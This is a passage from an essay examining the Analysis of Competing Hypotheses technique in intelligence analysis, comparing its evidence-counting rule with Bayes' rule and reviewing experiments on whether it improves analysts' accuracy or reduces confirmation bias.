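The count goes wrong because it gives each mark the same weight. Items 1 and 2 each favour B by only about 1.2 to 1, and together by about 1.5 to 1, while item 3 favours A by 6 to 1.

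The starting odds also matter, but the count is two marks to one whatever they are. If A began at 90%, the evidence raises its odds from 9 to 1 to about 36 to 1, or just over 97%. If A began at 10%, the same evidence raises it only to about 31%, and B is still more likely.

Heuer sets no numerical threshold for "inconsistent", but any threshold other than 0.5 would also cause errors, because the strength of evidence depends on how its probabilities under the hypotheses compare. Suppose the commander has moved his savings to a bank in a particular small country. The chance of that exact move might be 2% if he is planning a coup and 0.1% if his family is on a medical trip. An analyst could reasonably find it surprising under both hypotheses, mark it inconsistent with both and delete it as undiagnostic, although it favours the coup by 20 to 1. An analyst could also dismiss evidence that looks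 consistent with both hypotheses. Five independent items, each with a probability of 99% under one hypothesis and 55% under the other, would together favour the first by about 19 to 1.

Heuer understood diagnosticity correctly. In his example about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993, he treats more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents as diagnostic because they are more probable if Iraq is planning to retaliate than if it is not. Bayes' rule weighs evidence the same way. The method goes wrong afterwards, when analysts turn this comparison into letters and count only one of the letters.

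### Support, base rates and dependence

Discarding the supporting evidence can reverse a conclusion even when every rating is sensible. Suppose that analysts initially consider the coup and the medical trip equally probable. Three reports suggest that the commander is plotting: he is meeting officers from other garrisons, putting loyal men in charge of the armoury and avoiding the telephone. Each has a probability of 90% if he is planning a coup and 50% if he is not. A fourth report, that he has asked for leave during the election, has a probability of 25% if he is planning a coup and 50% if he is not.

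The analysts would probably rate the first three reports as consistent with a coup and neutral for the medical trip, so none of them counts against any hypothesis. The request for leave is inconsistent with a coup, so the coup has one mark against it and the medical trip, with none, ranks first. Multiplying the likelihood ratios instead favours the coup by nearly 3 to 1. The three reports support the coup because they would be less expected without one, but the matrix cannot register this unless the analysts rate them as inconsistent with a medical trip.

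The matrix has no place for base rates, and none of the eight steps requires the analyst to record how probable each hypothesis was at the start. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, note that ACH offers no guidance on how to revise prior beliefs, and that its results can depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others. This is usually the case when the question is whether something rare is about to happen. Very few unusual religious groups ever attack anyone, so a careful analyst of Aum Shinrikyo would have started with a high probability that the cult was harmless, then asked whether the traces of sarin were strong enough evidence to outweigh it.

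The lack of base rates is a particular problem for hypotheses about deception. A competent deceiver makes the evidence look innocent, so almost nothing is inconsistent with deception. The hypothesis "They are deceiving us" will collect few marks of inconsistency and rank near the top in most matrices, even if the country rarely deceives anyone. Heuer is right that analysts should not dismiss deception just because they see no sign of it, but analysts who keep it in the matrix need to give it a starting probability. Otherwise, it will rank highly just because so little evidence can count against it.

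A third gap is that Heuer has analysts rate the rows of evidence one at a time, with no step for checking whether two rows have the same origin. If three newspapers had repeated the story about sarin and the analyst had given each its own row, the "kooky cult" hypothesis would have had four marks against it instead of two, even though all three stories relied on one soil sample. Heuer's sixth step does tell analysts to examine the sources of their key evidence, but the check is for manipulation and error, so an analyst could still count a sound report three times.

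The philosopher Nicholaos Jones has raised the related problem that two analysts can agree on all the facts and on how diagnostic they are, yet rank the hypotheses differently because they have divided the evidence into items differently. For example, the second row of the Tokyo matrix records that the group ran candidates for parliament. Another analyst might have split this into three rows: the group founded a party, its leader stood as a candidate, and his followers campaigned in the streets. Each is as inconsistent with a terrorist group as the original row was. The terrorist group hypothesis would then have three marks against it, the kooky cult hypothesis would still have two, and the analyst would conclude that the group was probably harmless.

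Tim van Gelder, who works on ways of diagramming arguments, has proposed replacing the matrix with a "hypothesis map", in which arguments and counterarguments branch out below each hypothesis. An analyst can put the three facts about the election under a single argument on the map and see that they make one point. The map does not calculate a probability, though, so it helps more with organising evidence than with weighing it.

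Bayes' rule does not remove the problem of dependence either. An analyst who multiplies the likelihood ratios of three copies of one report will overstate the case as badly as one who counts them as three marks. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation of the right answer to a test problem assumes independence for simplicity. Under Bayes' rule, the correct question for each further item is how probable it is under each hypothesis, given the evidence already counted. Once a newspaper story has been counted, another newspaper's copy of it is about equally probable under every hypothesis, so the copy adds almost nothing.

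### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of ACH can answer the invented worked case by weighting the evidence. Heuer himself uses a double minus for a very strong argument against a hypothesis, and later versions of ACH add up weighted marks. If item 3 counts double against B, the hypotheses tie at two marks each. This is an improvement, but the evidence still favours A by 4 to 1.

Adding up scores always gives the right answer for independent items if each item's score is the number of times it doubles the odds. Item 3 multiplies the odds of A by 6, which is about 2.6 doublings. Items 1 and 2 each favour B by about 0.3 of a doubling. The total is 2 doublings in favour of A, or odds of 4 to 1. The base rate can have its own row. Starting odds of 9 to 1 are worth about 3.2 doublings, which brings the total to 5.2, or about 36 to 1. Adding up a column of scores is therefore sound, but it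 is a mistake to choose the scores without regard to likelihood ratios and to leave out half of them.

Heuer suggests that in some cases analysts should replace the pluses and minuses with probabilities, estimating for each cell how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities. But Heuer makes this step optional, does not tell analysts to multiply the probabilities, and gives the base rate no formal place.

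Heuer also defends ACH more generally by telling analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." Analysts who know that item 3 is much the strongest can therefore favour A despite the count. This answers the charge that ACH forces people into absurd conclusions, but it also removes much of the reason to expect ACH to correct a bias. Heuer tells analysts who disagree with the matrix that they must have left out some factor that influences their thinking, and that they should add it. An analyst who is wrongly attached to a hypothesis can follow this advice and keep adding rows until the matrix favours that hypothesis.

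He also argues that ACH usually leaves people less sure of what they thought they knew, because they have spent time on the alternatives. That helps an overconfident analyst. But the technique has no check on how much confidence to give up, and someone with good reason to be 97% sure of A would be wrong to drop to 60%.

The matrix is most defensible as a record, because a colleague who disagrees can point to a cell. Someone checking the Tokyo example could notice that the result depends on one newspaper report, that three rows come from one election campaign, or that a terrorist group might well run for parliament. This benefit doesn't depend on the final count, so the mathematical objections don't affect it. But a reader can only check what the analyst wrote down, which may not include the base rate, and can't easily dispute a letter in a cell when nobody has defined it. Dhami and colleagues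 stress this vagueness. ACH has no stated criterion for "consistent", so one analyst may use it to mean "possible if the hypothesis is true" and another to mean "likely if it is true".

The objections about supporting evidence and unequal weights therefore apply to the count but not to the matrix, since an analyst can fill the same cells with probabilities and use all of them. The objection about dependence also holds, but it applies to careless uses of Bayes' rule too. The neglect of base rates is harder to defend, because weighting the marks or recording all the evidence doesn't supply a base rate, and no step of the procedure calls for one. Heuer does allow assumptions in the list of evidence, so an analyst could add the base rate as a row, but a single C or I would be the same whether the odds were 2 to 1 or 1,000 to 1.

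An analyst could fix most of this by writing down the starting odds, putting a probability in every cell and entering reports from one source as one item. The result would be Bayes' rule laid out as a matrix, but it would be harder to teach and would require numerical estimates that analysts often have little basis for.

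## Experiments on competing hypotheses with a known right answer

The mathematical argument against ACH's count doesn't settle whether analysts should use the technique. People who rely on their own judgment may forget the base rate or cling to the first explanation they thought of, and even a faulty procedure could leave them better off. To find out, researchers have to teach some people ACH, let others work as they like, and compare the answers. Real intelligence questions are poorly suited to this because the truth may not come out for years, and a single outcome reveals little about whether 70% was a sensible probability. A few researchers have therefore invented problems for which Bayes' rule gives the correct probability.

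### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most direct test used 50 British intelligence analysts who had signed up for a training course. On average, they were 28 years old and had worked as analysts for 14 months. Half were randomly chosen to learn ACH before the test, and the other half learned it afterwards. Two papers describe this experiment, so their results count as one piece of evidence. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, report how accurate and coherent the analysts' probabilities were. Dhami and colleagues report what the analysts wrote down while working out those probabilities.

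The analysts read that their government had captured a randomly chosen man in an invented region with four tribes. They learned each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. For example, 90% of the Conda were under 40, compared with 10% of the Acanda. They also learned which of the 12 characteristics the man had, and that he had taken a truth serum, so they could rule out lies. The ACH group worked through the eight steps on paper. The comparison group got blank pages and was asked to consider all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. Everyone then gave a probability for each tribe.

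The researchers calculated the right answers with Bayes' rule, assuming that the characteristics were independent within each tribe. The table also uses their figures to show the effects of two mistakes. The "evidence alone" column ignores the tribes' sizes by starting every tribe at 25%. The last column marks an item as inconsistent with a tribe whenever its probability in that tribe is below 50%.

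| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from evidence alone | Right answer | Marks against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% | 5 |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% | 5 |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% | 5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% | 7 |

An analyst who weighed the evidence perfectly but forgot the tribes' sizes would choose the Acanda, who are the least likely. ACH's count leaves three tribes tied and puts the Dengo last, although they are the second most likely. Giving a double mark to items with a probability of only 10% leaves the same three tribes tied. The Conda come out ahead only if the analyst uses the double marks and also deletes the rows on employment and social status, where the man's characteristics are improbable in every tribe. ACH can reach the right answer here, the Conda, but only through choices that it leaves to the analyst.

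Neither group did well. The probabilities were wrong by 26 percentage points on average in the ACH group and by 21 in the comparison group, while random numbers would have been wrong by 33. The gap between the groups could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point advantage for ACH to an 11-point disadvantage. The two groups also ranked the hypotheses about equally badly, which matters because advocates could argue that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, not produce exact percentages. The average correlation with the correct order was 0.29 for the ACH group and 0.24 for the others, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nine of the 25 ACH analysts chose the Conda as the most likely tribe, as did 8 of the 24 others who reached a conclusion. Guessing would have produced about six in each group.

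The probabilities for the four tribes should also have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the comparison group, though this difference too could be due to chance. People tend to assign more total probability to a possibility when it is split into several parts, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. When the researchers asked only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, both groups' totals were close to 100%. ACH does not prevent the unpacking effect, because analysts never have to divide 100% among the columns of the matrix.

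ACH did clearly help analysts judge how useful each characteristic was for identifying the tribe. The researchers compared the analysts' ratings of usefulness with how much each characteristic actually improves the chance of a correct guess. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the comparison group, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Heuer's instruction to work along the rows therefore seems to have its intended effect.

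The benefit did not extend to the accuracy of the analysts' probabilities, however. In the comparison group, analysts who were better at spotting useful evidence also gave more accurate probabilities, but in the ACH group the two were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working along the rows draws attention to the evidence, but that the count then combines the ratings too crudely to use what the analysts noticed. They call this explanation speculative, and they had not predicted the pattern, so the finding needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

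### What the analysts did with the technique

The written work shows where the trained analysts did better and where they did worse. Some comparison group totals are below 25 because some members did not write enough for the researchers to judge.

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the items were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
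| Tested how far the conclusion depended on key items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Applied their own scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |

Half a day of training in ACH made the analysts more thorough in the ways its designers intended. It also seems to have made them more likely to ignore the base rates, which were printed on the page and decide the answer in this problem. Of the 25 trained analysts, 22 ignored the base rates, compared with about half of the comparison group.

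The inconsistency also weakens the case for using the matrix as a record of an analyst's reasoning. Nine of the ACH analysts reached a conclusion that didn't follow from their own revised matrix. Heuer allows this, but a colleague checking one of those matrices would not have found the reasoning behind the conclusion.

Of the 25, 5 counted only the evidence against each hypothesis, as the course taught, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. A defender of ACH can fairly object that the experiment tested a half-day course and left the written procedure largely untested. This somewhat weakens the claim that the counting rule itself harmed anyone. It matters less to an agency deciding whether to run the course, because the agency can only get the behaviour its training produces.

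Sixteen of the 25 analysts in the comparison group drew a matrix without being asked, and 14 of those put the tribes across the top, as Heuer does. The experiment therefore compared ACH with methods that analysts improvised, some of which looked much like ACH. That makes a large difference between the groups less likely, and it suggests that a matrix comes naturally to analysts who have a page of figures to compare.

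### Overlapping evidence and doubtful informants

Double counting is one of the gaps in Heuer's procedure, and the tribe problem does not test for it. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) did. Volunteers playing the part of analysts judged three hypotheses using evidence that included two perfectly correlated items, so anyone who knew one could work out the other. ACH users tended to rate the two as though they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Pointing out the overlap may encourage people to copy the ratings from one row to the next.

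The researchers also tested a rival method that took people through Bayes' rule in separate parts. It didn't improve accuracy or deal with the overlap either, so replacing ACH with a Bayesian worksheet may not solve these problems. ACH also made people's probabilities less coherent. Averages of several people's judgments were less accurate after those people used ACH than before, and the gap widened as the researchers averaged more people.

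All this evidence was numerical and perfectly reliable, which intelligence seldom is. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, evidence more like real reports. In each of six cases, someone suspected of painting graffiti was either a gang member or a street artist. A background check found one of these "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants then gave their opinions. Each opinion had a NATO code, with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the claim's credibility. A1 means a completely credible claim from a completely reliable source, while F3 means a "possibly true" claim from a source whose reliability nobody can judge.

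Before seeing the cases, each participant gave a probability for each phrase and code. On average, they took "likely" to mean 68% and gave an A1 report an 83% chance of being accurate. The researchers then applied Bayes' rule to each person's own figures. Suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 75%, and gives an A1 report a 95% chance of being accurate and an F3 report a 55% chance. The background check points to a street artist, at odds of 3 to 1. An F3 informant agrees, which raises the odds to about 3.7 to 1. An A1 informant then says the suspect is in a gang, which favours the gang by 19 to 1. The participant should end up at about 5 to 1 in favour of the gang, or 84%.

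This standard shows whether people's conclusions follow from what they believe about the evidence. It measures coherence and can't measure accuracy, because the participants' own readings of the phrases have no correct values. On that measure both groups fell well short:

- They gave the two hypotheses probabilities that added up to more than 100%, by 13 to 21 points on average, and the excess was larger when the evidence was stronger.
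- Their probabilities favoured the same hypothesis as Bayes' rule in only about 65% of cases.
- They chose the hypothesis that they had just rated more probable in only 74% of cases.
- They were too cautious. The probabilities from Bayes' rule were 33 points away from 50% on average, and the participants' own, after adjustment to add up to 100%, were only 13 points away.

There was no statistically significant difference between the ACH group and the others on any of these. The cases also came in pairs in which the same evidence pointed in opposite directions, so a consistent judge would give mirror-image answers. The ACH group's answers to a pair differed by 22 points on average and the other group's by 18, a gap of borderline statistical significance.

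The matrices also showed another error. If a participant thinks an informant is right half the time, the informant's report should not change how likely either hypothesis seems. ACH users still gave such reports about 30% of the weight they gave to perfectly reliable ones, so three of them could nearly cancel out one perfectly reliable report. The researchers did not collect ratings from the comparison group, so people who don't use ACH may make the same mistake.

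The study had 227 participants, so a small sample is a less convincing explanation for the lack of benefit. But they were not analysts, and their only training in ACH was one introductory slide and instructions along the way.

### What did raise accuracy

Mandel and colleagues improved the 50 analysts' answers without asking them anything further. They used recalibration, which means adjusting people's stated probabilities by a fixed rule, in this case one that made the numbers coherent.

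Suppose an analyst gives a 70% probability to A and 50% to not-A. These add up to 120%, which is 20 points too high. Nothing indicates which number is wrong, so the correction splits the excess equally and subtracts 10 points from each. The result, 60% and 40%, is the closest pair to the analyst's numbers that adds up to 100%. If the analyst gives four hypotheses 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is again 20 points too high, and subtracting 5 points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

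The correction helps because part of the error is certain. If the true probability of A is 65%, the original numbers are wrong by 5 and 15 points, an average of 10, and the corrected numbers are wrong by 5 each. If the true probability is 90%, the average error is 30 points both before and after. With two hypotheses, the correction can never increase the average error, but it doesn't change which hypothesis the analyst favors, even if that hypothesis is wrong.

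In the tribe experiment, the correction reduced the average error by 35%, from 23 points to 15. It also reduced the gap between the ACH group and the others to about one point. Most of the ACH group's error came from the totals, because four probabilities that add up to 177% must be wrong by an average of at least 19 points. A simpler correction, dividing each probability by the total, reduced the average error to 13 points.

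The researchers then averaged several analysts' corrected probabilities. One analyst's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The average of all 50 was off by 9 points, 61% less than the typical analyst's original error. Averaging three analysts was enough to get most of the gain, so a small office could use this method.

The 61% figure overstates how much the method helped, because when the researchers corrected and averaged random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount. Many random answers average out to about 25% for every tribe, which is wrong by only about 13 points because none of the right answers is extreme. Ignoring the evidence and answering with each tribe's share of the population would have been wrong by about 10 points, and the corrected average of fifty trained professionals' answers was barely better.

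The stronger evidence for averaging comes from how the analysts ranked the hypotheses. As the researchers averaged more analysts' answers, the result came steadily closer to the correct ranking of the tribes, which never happened with random numbers. The analysts evidently had some knowledge that was too slight to show in any one person's answer.

Agencies can also recalibrate from their own records. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work in which real intelligence forecasts were underconfident, and making the probabilities more extreme removed much of that bias. If events that an office calls 70% likely happen 85% of the time, it can treat its next 70% forecast as 85%. This requires a long record of scored forecasts, and a correction learned from routine questions could do harm on an unusual one. Analysts were overconfident about Iraq's weapons, and pushing their probabilities further from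 50% would have made the estimate worse.

Weighting the average by coherence has had mixed results. Mandel and colleagues gave more weight to analysts whose original answers were closer to coherent, and this did slightly worse than the plain average. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that such weighting can help, partly because people who give coherent answers tend to know more, but that it sometimes reduces accuracy.

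Training is another option, if it teaches something other than ACH. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested 43 analysts before and after a brief lesson in laying out a problem as a tree of counts, much like the earlier example of 1,000 years with 20 coups. Their probabilities became more coherent, and the share who always chose the category they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%. The second test came immediately after the lesson, so it is not known whether the improvement lasted.

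Some evidence also comes from working analysts. The American agencies run a classified prediction market where analysts bet on events, and the price serves as a combined probability. One comparison found its forecasts substantially more accurate than those in conventional reports. Mandel (2019), though he favours aggregation, urged some scepticism about that result and about the idea that the wisdom of the crowd explained it.

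Analysts could correct and average their probabilities after using any method, including ACH, with almost no extra work. But this requires numerical probabilities from several people for the same list of hypotheses. If all of them leave out the true explanation, the average will too. An average also doesn't show a policymaker the reasons for a judgment, which a matrix can at least partly do.

### How far the results reach

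The tribe experiment had 25 analysts in each group, which is too few to detect a modest effect. The researchers could not add more because the organisation changed its training. The results make a large benefit from ACH unlikely on that kind of problem, but they are consistent with a small benefit or a moderate harm.

The trainees were also beginners. Someone who has built 50 matrices may rate evidence more consistently than someone who learned the method that morning, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to test this. Even if practice helps, agencies that teach ACH in a half-day course have little reason to expect better results unless they also give analysts regular practice.

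The numerical tasks are a more serious limitation. Analysts seldom know that 75% of a group speaks a certain language, and they don't usually report in exact percentages. Under the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), they express probabilities in a standard set of words. Mandel and colleagues answer that if ACH doesn't help with clear evidence, there is no reason to expect it to help with unclear evidence. This is persuasive about the rating and counting, which should be easiest when the evidence is clear. It is less persuasive about the first step, listing the hypotheses, because the tribe problem supplied all four and 48 of the 50 analysts identified them. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether ACH makes analysts think of explanations they would have missed, which some may consider its main value.

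Everyone in the tribe experiment and all the online participants also worked alone, so these results don't show whether discussion among colleagues has the benefits that Heuer and Pherson claim.

The same few people did most of this work. Mandel is an author of all four papers that compare ACH with something else, and Karvetski of three. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, published the year the tribe results appeared, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) urged the agencies to give up the belief that an imperfect technique is better than nothing. Random assignment and answers fixed by calculation leave little room for researchers' opinions to affect the scores, but opinions can still affect the choice of problem. The four tribes had very uneven base rates, which ACH handles badly. Many real intelligence questions also have uneven base rates, so the choice is defensible,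 but four equally large tribes would have been more favorable to ACH.

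## Experiments on competing hypotheses with realistic case files

The analysts who judged the four tribes had no reason to hope that the prisoner came from any particular one. The tribe problem is therefore a poor test of confirmation bias, which Heuer most wanted ACH to correct, because people can only favor evidence for a belief they already hold. People form beliefs more easily about a story with suspects, motives and experts who disagree, and several researchers have given people case files of that kind. These files are more realistic but usually have no known right answer, so most of the researchers measure bias rather than accuracy. They record what a person believes, show the person new evidence, and check whether the person judges it more favorably when it fits the belief.

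### Two problems for military analysts

Robert Folker, a master sergeant in the US Air Force, ran the earliest of these tests at military intelligence centres that serve American regional commanders. His paper, published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in January 2000, compared analysts who used structured hypothesis testing with analysts who used less formal methods. Both of his problems had a correct answer, so he could score the analysts' responses, unlike most later researchers. Each problem had fewer than 20 items of evidence. According to Artner and colleagues, the structured method markedly improved accuracy on one problem and had little effect on the other.

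ACH's success on one of Folker's two problems is hard to interpret. The method's count suits some sets of evidence better than others, so the gain may come from the problem chosen. Folker would have needed to test many more problems to learn which kinds of question it suits. The favourable half of the result still reached a wide audience through the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), which reported that Folker had found a significant advantage for ACH over less formal approaches.

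### The explosion on the USS Iowa

A 1989 experiment with pairs of US Army intelligence analysts had already shown confirmation bias in a realistic task. The analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would attack along, then received three batches of 15 reports. Each batch supported the two most likely routes equally, but the analysts were generally confident in whichever route they had chosen first, and their confidence tended to grow. They usually recognised when a report counted against their choice, but they gave it less weight and sometimes took it for enemy deception.

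Paul Lehner, one of the researchers behind that experiment, later tested ACH as a remedy with colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, which does research for the US government. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) used the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa as their case. Nobody has conclusively established its cause. The researchers offered three theories: that a sailor rammed the bags of gunpowder in too hard, that friction produced a spark, and that the gun captain hid an incendiary device to kill himself and others.

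Their 24 volunteers worked for a large research company, and half had experience in intelligence analysis, with a median of 9.5 years. The researchers randomly assigned 12 of the volunteers to ACH and emailed everyone 60 items of evidence, divided into four batches. The ACH group read a tutorial, then filled in a matrix as they went, rating each item against each theory from −2 to +2. The others only read the evidence, and filled in the same matrix at the end. After every batch, everyone divided 100 points among the three theories.

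The researchers arranged the evidence to mislead at first. The first 30 items included nothing against any theory and made ramming and the gun captain look most likely. By the end, according to the researchers' ratings, two items counted against friction, four against ramming and five against the gun captain. Someone who followed ACH's rule and agreed with those ratings would have ranked friction first.

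Neither group did so on average. The ACH group ended with 36 points for ramming and 32 for each of the other two theories, and the comparison group with 43 and 29. Since the first batch, friction had gained about 9 points in the ACH group and lost about 2 in the comparison group, but individual answers varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. Some participants also disagreed with the researchers about what the evidence meant, so they may have had sound reasons for preferring another theory.

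The researchers measured confirmation bias by the correlation between people's confidence in a theory and their ratings of the next batch of evidence about it. A correlation of zero would mean that prior belief made no difference. The correlation was 0.28 in the ACH group and 0.36 in the comparison group, a gap that could also easily be due to chance. The bias mainly affected how much weight people gave the evidence. They almost never read evidence against a theory as evidence for it, or the reverse, but they might give +2 to an item that supported their favourite theory and +1 to an equally good item that supported another.

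The clearest effect appeared when the researchers separated people who had worked in intelligence from those who had not.

| Correlation between belief and later ratings | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No intelligence experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Intelligence experience | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

ACH greatly reduced bias among the novices but did not help the experienced analysts, for whom the difference in the table is within the range of chance. Novices who used ACH showed about as little bias as experienced analysts who did not. The experienced analysts may already have learned from experience what the novices learned from the matrix.

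The evidence for this well-known finding is thin. The researchers had not chosen people for their experience and called the even split between novices and experienced analysts fortunate. The p-value for the novices was very small because the test treated nine related answers from each of 12 people as 108 independent observations. The groups with and without ACH also filled in their matrices at different times. Novices without ACH who rated all 60 items after reaching a conclusion may have adjusted the ratings to fit it, which would exaggerate their bias. The researchers found no sign of this, but they checked only the experienced analysts.

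ACH also seems to have reduced a general tendency to see evidence as support, regardless of which theory people favoured. Both groups sometimes saw meaning in evidence that the researchers considered irrelevant to a theory. When they did, the comparison group usually took it as support (61 times out of 78), while the ACH group did so only about half the time (53 out of 101).

A later journal paper by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), also called *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, reports the same experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

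### Iraqi weapons and the order of evidence

Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence staff. She built her case file from an official American review's account of the intelligence that US agencies held on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Her experiment is therefore the closest in content to the failure that made ACH popular.

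Whitesmith looked for confirmation bias and for serial position effects, in which information counts for more because it came first (primacy) or last (recency). The two can look alike. She argues that the MITRE results fit primacy better than confirmation bias. The early evidence on the Iowa may have had more influence because people read it first, whether or not they had become attached to a theory. The distinction matters because an agency could reduce a pure order effect by having a second analyst read the file in a different order.

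Whitesmith found that ACH had no statistically significant effect on the share of people who showed confirmation bias or serial position effects, or on how much confirmation bias affected the analysis. Karvetski and Mandel cite this result as a reason to doubt that ACH reduces either bias. But the sample was small, with 7 British intelligence staff and 39 staff and students from King's College. Whitesmith calculated that a test of this size would detect a medium-sized effect only about 45% of the time and a small one about 23% of the time. Her result is therefore evidence against a large benefit, but ACH could still have a modest one.

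The possibility that someone was lying had the largest effect on how credible people found a report. The Cabinet Office's version of ACH asked participants to rate credibility but gave no guidance on how to judge it. The final score also excluded these ratings, which were where participants recorded their main worry about the evidence.

### Whether analysts have the bias

Two other experiments suggest that ACH got poor results partly because participants did not have the bias it is meant to correct.

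Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a scenario in which a suspect might be guilty of a crime. One group learned ACH, while the other received only information about cognitive bias. When choosing which further questions to investigate, both groups picked more that could clear the suspect than that could incriminate him, and they rated the exonerating evidence as more important. Both groups became less sure of his guilt by about the same amount. Only about a third of the students trained in ACH said they had used the matrix, and they gave it an average of 57 out of 100 for helpfulness.

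The lesson on bias may have made the comparison group careful, or the students may have learned in law school to look for reasons to doubt guilt. Either way, there was little confirmation bias for ACH to remove. In this experiment, ACH added nothing to a warning that takes a few minutes to read, at least for students who mostly did not use the matrix.

Dhami, one of the researchers behind the tribe experiment, and other colleagues later looked for the bias among 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each participant received short problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, with every item already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The researchers designed the problems so that people would give different patterns of answers depending on whether they counted only supporting evidence, counted only contrary evidence, or weighed both.

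About 66% of participants weighed both kinds of evidence, 19% relied on supporting evidence and 15% relied on contrary evidence. Most of them therefore already avoided the error that ACH targets, and used a fuller method than ACH's count. The researchers also changed how credible some of the evidence was, to see who would change their answer. Among participants who weighed both kinds of evidence, 98% changed their answer, compared with 73% of those who relied on supporting evidence and 33% of those who relied on contrary evidence. The 33% is a rough figure because the last group had only about nine members, but their approach was the closest to ACH's rule.

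These results weaken the case for having analysts use ACH routinely, but they are weaker evidence about its value when an agency needs it most, which is when its analysts already favor one hypothesis. The Dutch participants had no stake in either hypothesis, had not defended one in print, and had no manager who expected a particular answer. The analysts who judged Iraq's weapons in 2002 shared a long-held presumption. Someone who weighs 12 labelled items fairly in a classroom can still explain away a report that contradicts a decade of their own work.

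### Layouts and looser procedures

In the same project, Dhami and her colleagues tested the layout of the matrix on 161 staff and students at a British university. One group saw Heuer's arrangement, another saw it turned on its side, with a row for each hypothesis, and a third read a paragraph about each hypothesis. On the problem that exposed people who counted only supporting evidence, most people with Heuer's layout and most of those with paragraphs made that mistake, while most people with the sideways matrix did not. The layout made no difference to how people responded to changes in credibility, with 75% to 78% of each group changing their answer.

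The sideways matrix puts all the evidence on one hypothesis in one row, which makes it easier to add up. But working item by item, as Heuer's layout encourages, seems to have helped analysts in the tribe experiment spot useful evidence, so analysts may need to read the matrix in both directions. Heuer's steps include both, but in his layout judging a hypothesis means reading down a column, which the researchers suspect is harder on the eyes and memory.

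Another change is to drop the fixed order of steps. Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University and her colleagues interviewed nine current and former analysts about how they worked, then built TRACE, a web application that helps people reason but lets them decide what to do and when. The researchers recruited American graduates online and had them solve invented cases with TRACE, with a technique that imposed a set sequence of steps, or with no aid. The written reasoning of people who used TRACE scored higher for quality than that of both other groups.

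This is the only one of these experiments that directly compares looser and stricter support, and the team was testing its own tool. The strict technique differed from ACH because it had no matrix and let people use supporting evidence to rank the hypotheses, so the result is evidence against a compulsory sequence of steps in general, and only indirectly against ACH. Better reasoning on paper also doesn't always lead to better answers. In the tribe experiment, the ACH group was more thorough than the other groups but no more accurate.

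### Six experiments together

In 2024 the cognitive scientist John Wilcox and Mandel published a critical review of the experiments on ACH, covering seven articles and six experiments. A reader's notes on the annotation website Hypothesis (2024) list who took part in each experiment, and the table adds the main results.

| Experiment | Participants | Of whom in intelligence | Effect of ACH |
|---|---|---|---|
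| USS Iowa | 24 | 12 | Less bias, but only among novices |
| Four tribes | 50 | 50 | Better eye for useful evidence; no gain in accuracy; more neglect of base rates |
| Overlapping evidence | 147 | 0 | Less coherent probabilities |
| Graffiti suspects | 227 | 0 | No clear difference |
| Iraqi weapons | 46 | 7 | No clear difference |
| Criminal suspect | 191 | 0 | No difference |

Wilcox and Mandel concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may harm it, although parts of it might be useful. They advised agencies not to make the training or the technique compulsory. They also warned that analysts trying to correct confirmation bias could make the opposite mistake and look too hard for reasons to reject a true hypothesis.

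Their conclusion that ACH has no general benefit is better supported than their conclusion that it does harm. Mandel helped to run three of the six experiments, but the other three came from separate teams in different countries, and none of those found a general benefit either. The evidence of harm comes almost entirely from Mandel's own experiments, which used numerical tasks that tend to expose the flaws in how ACH counts evidence. Folker's two tests are not among the six, but including them would add only a gain in accuracy on one problem, which is too little to change the overall result.

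The six experiments had 685 participants, 69 of whom had worked in intelligence. This is limited evidence for judging a technique that agencies have taught to thousands of people, but it is more than the technique's advocates have produced in its favour.

### What laboratory tests leave out

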